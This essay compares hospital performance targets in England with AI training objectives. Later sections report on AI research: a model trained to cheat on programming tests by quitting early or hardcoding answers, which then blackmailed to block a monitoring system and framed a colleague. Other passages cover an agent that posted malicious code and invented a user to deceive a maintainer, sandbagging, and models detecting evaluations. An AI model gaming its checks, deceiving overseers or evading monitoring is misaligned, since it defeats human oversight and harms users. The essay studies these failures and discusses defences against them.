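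The most surprising evidence comes from the peak itself. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found an enormous spike in departures just before four hours. Bevan and Hood had treated the peak as a sign of gaming. Gruber and colleagues used it to estimate whether the deadline saved lives, in three steps:

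1. **Estimate the waits without a deadline.** They set aside patients who left between 3 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes, fitted a smooth curve to everyone else's waits, and ran the curve through the gap. The real data have more departures than the curve just before four hours and fewer after it. The surplus shows how many patients the deadline moved forward.
2. **Work out how many deaths to expect.** Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients who leave in the fourth hour would have left then anyway, and that 2% of such patients die within 30 days. The other 40 would have left later, and patients who leave later have a death rate of 4%. If the deadline had no effect on anyone's health, the death rate for the whole group would be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.8%.
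3. **Compare this with the deaths that occurred.** If only 2.4% of the group died, the deadline prevented 0.4 deaths per 100 patients, which is 14% of the expected number.

The inputs in this example are invented, but the result matches the study's. The researchers estimated that the deadline shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 19 minutes and lowered their 30-day death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. The estimated reduction after a year was 3.1%.

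The critics were partly right. The deadline led doctors to admit about 12% more of these patients to a ward, with no detectable extra treatment. Doctors seem to have made these extra admissions mostly to meet the deadline, and they helped raise the cost of care by about 5%. However, deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits had shortened most, not for those where admissions had risen most. This suggests that shorter waits, rather than the unnecessary admissions, saved lives.

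A spike at four hours could also come from staff writing down false times. The researchers reply that in 2011–12 nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points and risked fines, though they could easily have avoided this by falsifying their records. False times would not explain the additional admissions either.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that the patients the deadline moved forward were typical of everyone who would have stayed beyond four hours. If doctors instead hurried through the patients who were less ill, fewer of that group would have died anyway, and the method would wrongly count that as an effect of the deadline. The researchers checked the data they had and found that the patients moved forward were similar in age, in how often they came by ambulance and in their predicted risk of death, though slightly more of them were women.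 This check is reassuring but not conclusive, because a doctor at the bedside can see things that the records leave out.

The study also has no data from before the target and no comparison group. It estimates the short-run effect of removing the deadline while keeping the staff and computer systems that hospitals had built up around it, not the effect of the whole policy since 2004. By 2011 the star ratings had gone and hospitals faced fines for missing the target, so the result may not apply to the earlier regime. The study would not detect harm to people outside the department, such as someone waiting for an ambulance that was stuck in the queue. The 14% fall in deaths is therefore uncertain, but the study still seriously challenges the claim that the spike alone proves the target hurt patients.

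### Three decades of reform, and the return of league tables

The best evidence for targets comes from the health service, but the wider record of reform in Britain is less encouraging. In 1991 Hood had complained that there was little independent evidence about such reforms. His 2015 book with Ruth Dixon, *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?*, examined three decades of reform in British central government and concluded that government ended up costing a bit more and working a bit worse. Running costs rose in real terms, as did complaints and legal challenges.

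That verdict concerns government departments, not hospitals. Hood and Dixon's figures count against the promise that the reforms would make government cheaper, but they do not show that the reforms made it worse. There was no unreformed Britain for comparison, and complaints can also rise because people expect more or find it easier to complain. English waiting times improved during a large increase in health spending. The studies tried to allow for this, but more money probably made the targets easier to meet.

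England has since resumed ranking its hospitals. In September 2025 NHS England, the body that oversees the service, began publishing quarterly league tables that sort trusts into four bands, based partly on waits for operations and in emergency departments. The government promised the best performers more freedom and said it would link senior managers' pay to results. Under the rules for the first tables, a trust running a deficit could not rise above the third band, however well it treated its patients.

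## How far the comparison with AI objectives holds

English hospitals made real improvements under targets, but they also gamed the figures. Writers on AI who mention this history have mostly discussed only the gaming.

### Who uses the precedent

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, make the fullest use of the comparison. To train a model, a developer picks a cost function, a formula that scores how badly the model is doing, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower that score. They argue that the measure is therefore the target by definition, and conclude that AI heightens any risks of optimizing a measure.

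The English hospitals are their most detailed example of gaming. They take the three kinds of gaming and several of the emergency-department tricks from Bevan and Hood, but leave out the fall in waiting times that the same paper reports. They also simplify a figure, writing that officially 90% of patients left emergency departments within four hours, while only 69% of patients said they had. In the original, 139 of 158 hospital trusts had reached the 90% level, so the gap is real but less exact than it looks. They don't cite Muller. The blog post that grew into the paper, Thomas (2019), *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, mentions neither Muller nor the hospitals.

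Most of their other cases concern people who game software. Essay-grading programs give high marks to computer-generated gibberish if it has enough long words, and sellers buy fake reviews to climb the rankings on shopping sites. In these cases the software takes the place of the ministry, and people take the place of the hospital. The hospital evidence applies fairly directly to these cases because people do the gaming in both.

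Writers on AI safety more often compare the AI system to the hospital. They worry about specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written without achieving what its designers intended. Thomas and Uminsky mention this problem but mostly set it aside.

Later writing on AI seems to use this history explicitly only rarely and briefly. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, applies the phrase "the tyranny of metrics" to universities and cites Thomas and Uminsky on AI soon afterwards. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites Muller for the point that indicators can displace the purpose behind them, but it is about scientific reviewing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares AI benchmarks, the standard tests for ranking models, with teaching to the test.

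Goodhart's law appears throughout the literature on AI risk, but New Public Management is a minor precedent there. General surveys tend to use examples involving rats instead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the reward that French officials in Hanoi offered for rat tails in 1902, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes laboratory rats so fixed on an artificial reward that mothers abandoned their pups.

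### Four ways for a measure to fail

Every trained model has a measure as its target, including the models that do what their designers hoped. Thomas and Uminsky's argument therefore doesn't say when to expect harm. It is also unclear whether failures in schools, ecology and machine learning have a common cause or merely look alike, a question that *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) takes up. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, make some headway by separating four mechanisms:

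- Regressional failure comes from chance. A score is partly merit and partly luck, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest, whose real merit is lower than their scores suggest. No inexact measure escapes this.
- Extremal failure occurs when a measure works in the ordinary range but not far outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
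- Causal failure occurs when the people in charge break the link between measure and goal by acting on it. If a company fills a windy valley with windmills, they can slow the wind that made the site attractive.
- Adversarial failure is the work of someone else, who has different goals. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

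Nearly all the documented gaming in the health service was adversarial. Ministers chose the measures, and managers trying to protect their jobs altered recorded ambulance times or moved effort away from work that had no target.

Regressional failure must have occurred as well, though none of the studies of star ratings isolated it. Bevan and Hood's remarks on surgeons' published death rates, which are around 2%, give an idea of its size. A surgeon who operates on 100 patients a year would expect two deaths, and one more death through bad luck would raise her rate by half. A ministry that gave an annual prize to the surgeon with the lowest rate would largely be rewarding luck.

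Gruber and colleagues estimate that the four-hour deadline in emergency departments reduced deaths, which suggests that shorter waits themselves helped patients. If their method is sound, this target did not suffer causal failure. It would have if short waits were only a sign of a well-run department, because forcing waits down would then have done nothing for patients.

Extremal failure hardly appears in the record, probably because the targets had pass marks. An ambulance service gained little by reaching 95% of urgent calls in time rather than 76%, and Bevan and Hood observed that services aimed to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it. Services therefore had little reason to push the measure into an unfamiliar range. AI developers often push a measure that far because they keep training while the score keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant think Goodhart effects matter more when more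 power is used to optimize the proxy, and they consider AI an especially critical case for that reason. This record is therefore a poor guide to the failure that very strong optimization is most likely to cause.

### When a high score stops meaning quality

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how far one can push a measure before it stops helping. They write

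M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. They then look at the options with the highest M and ask how good these are by the standard of G. The answer depends on how common very large discrepancies are, compared with very large values of the goal.

If quality and the score's error in measuring it both follow a bell curve, where huge values almost never occur, choosing high scores still serves the goal, and the link between score and quality weakens extremely slowly. Huge errors are much more common under a power law. If quality also has an upper limit, the top scores consist mostly of error, and a higher score among them can even go with lower quality. But if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, the measure is excellent for the top scores.

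Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate programs, 1,000 at each level of quality from 1 to 10, and an automatic grader to score them. In the first case, the grader's scores are always off by less than half a point. In the second, the grader also has a bug. One in every 100 programs at each level of quality happens to trigger it and gets a random bonus of 100 to 1,000 points.

| Programs the developer keeps | Average quality with small errors only | Average quality with the bug |
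|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Top 5,000 by score | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Top 1,000 by score | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Top 100 by score | 10.0 | 5.5 |

Moderate selection works well in both cases. But with the bug, if a developer keeps only the top 100 programs, all of them will have triggered it, and they will be no better on average than programs chosen at random. Even if she had checked 50 random programs beforehand, she might have missed the problem, because there would have been a 60% chance that none of them had triggered the bug.

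El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when large discrepancies between a measure and its goal are common. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, which would be very high for a social indicator, one should select no more narrowly than about the top half. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows. The measure underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the best had a true value of 56,539, while the one with the highest measured score had a true value of 986.

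Most of the theorems assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version without that assumption. The harder problem in practice is that a developer rarely knows how a real grader's errors are distributed. In the ambulance services, the errors from altered times were small compared with the largest gains. Managers who falsify figures have to keep them believable, which limits how large the discrepancy can get, but this limit does not apply to a training process.

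### Reward hacking

Developers who train models with rewards usually call specification gaming "reward hacking". Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, measured it in the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct solution could fail. A program could still pass by cheating, either by quitting before any test ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

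In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost 100% of the time by the end of training, which took only 24 steps. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on a version of the problems without the loopholes, and these models did not learn to cheat.

The model is much less capable than the best current ones, and its instructions contained hints about the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial systems cheat. It does show how completely a model can adopt a shortcut once training rewards it. No English target had so complete an effect. Even for ambulance times, the inspectors found corrections at only a minority of services.

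Models that had learned to cheat were also more likely to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by blackmailing someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. But when the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but otherwise behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. Bevan and Hood feared that gaming would spread from one manager to another, but they had no reason to consider whether a clerk who altered ambulance times would become more likely to commit unrelated misconduct.

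Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, draws a much larger conclusion from reward hacking. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). In Field's paraphrase, Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that this training gives models an incentive to score highly but does not teach them to help people.

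Christiano's example came from a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site, then invented a second user to help persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable. One incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, and the three-year forecast is an expert's judgement that also depends on how capable models become. But the incident is much closer to deliberate fraud than a program quitting early is.

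### Officials and models

Hospital staff understand the purpose of their work. A clerk who records a nine-minute wait as eight knows that the patient waited nine, and professional motives discourage many people from gaming targets. Bevan and Hood describe a London trust, St George's, that twice drew attention to its own poor results in heart and lung transplants in 2000 and stopped the operations before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates people who compete on a proxy but also care about the real goal. In the simulation, caring about the goal kept competition from pushing their practices entirely towards the proxy.

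Training makes behavior that scored well more likely next time, so a cheat that scores well becomes more frequent whether or not the model has anything like a plan to deceive. Standards in human institutions can also fall without anyone intending it. Braganza discusses a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which laboratories with less rigorous methods publish more and pass those methods on to more students, so rigor declines even though no scientist changes methods to get ahead. This is a better parallel for AI training than the falsified ambulance times, and it suggests that writers on AI have been drawing comparisons from the wrong part of the literature on metrics.

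The ratchet effect is a useful test of the parallel with officials because it depends on managers looking ahead to next year's target. A model that has learned only to score well on its current task has no reason to hold back. A more capable model might have one if it could foresee that a particular result would lead developers to retrain it. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Jose and Stastny mention it as a way models may resist training.

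Developers have a large advantage over ministers because they can run experiments. Economists studying the star ratings had to rely on comparisons with Scotland and Wales, whereas Jose and Stastny trained the same model five times in each of their main conditions, with and without the loopholes. Developers can also keep everything a model writes during training and read it later, but Bevan and Hood could not estimate what share of health service managers were gaming.

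However, optimization can be far stronger in AI training. A hospital manager tries a few tactics a year and has to persuade staff to adopt them. A training process can try a huge number of answers and reinforce whichever score best, including those that exploit a scoring fault nobody had noticed. In the buggy grader example, stronger optimization corresponds to keeping the top 100 programs instead of the top 1,000.

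### Remedies

Bevan and Hood proposed keeping targets but making it harder to predict what inspectors would check. Managers would know the general standard in advance but see the exact method only afterwards. Bevan and Hood compared this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working or what speed sets them off.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a hidden test, a set of tasks that developers keep out of training. Manheim recommends similar devices for metrics in general, including secrecy, random selection and choosing the measure after the event, but warns that they can seem unfair to the people being assessed and can weaken trust. These drawbacks matter less for a model, which has no career at stake. Secrecy still matters for the public, since outsiders cannot fully analyse a system if its developer conceals the metrics, as *The Pitfalls of "Security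 by Obscurity"* (2025) points out. Developers can also spoil a hidden test by adjusting the model until it passes, which makes the test another target.

A hidden test also fails if the subject can tell when it is happening. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on past death records would have identified him in 1988, but if he had known the threshold at the time, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. Christiano sees a similar difficulty with AI. He said in Toronto that models can detect a test and are already adjusting their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

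Independent audits are a more promising idea to borrow. Bevan and Hood wanted regular checks on the data behind the ratings, and suspected that ministers had avoided checking because they might find that their successes were false. An AI company that advertises its benchmark scores has a similar reason not to check. An audit of a coding model would mean reading a sample of its programs as well as counting the tests they pass. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, reading the programs would have caught the cheating quickly, because a command to quit before the tests is easy to see.

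Thomas and Uminsky have more confidence in using many measures at once, since it is harder to game several together. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and integrity. The star ratings are a reason for some caution, since a few key targets dominated them despite all the other measures. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining the measures into one score. This is reasonable when judging a finished model, but harder to follow in training, which usually needs a single number to raise or lower. Someone then has to decide how much weight each measure gets, and training will favour whichever has the most.

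Both pairs of writers also recommend using evidence other than metrics. Inspectors of nursing homes in America and Australia almost always get a useful tip-off from staff during a visit, and Bevan and Hood think a visit to Bristol might have revealed what the statistics had not, because staff there were distressed. Thomas and Uminsky would combine metrics with qualitative accounts and have the people affected by a system help design its measures.

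Users can supply such accounts of an AI system, but interviewing the model itself is risky. In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to stop the cheating from spoiling its other behaviour. Its answers then described the practice favourably, even under hostile questioning, which suggested that the training had worked. But after the model learned to cheat, it did worse on the misconduct tests than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

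Bevan and Hood expected their proposals to reduce gaming but not end it. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's similarly guarded view of AI, which is that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
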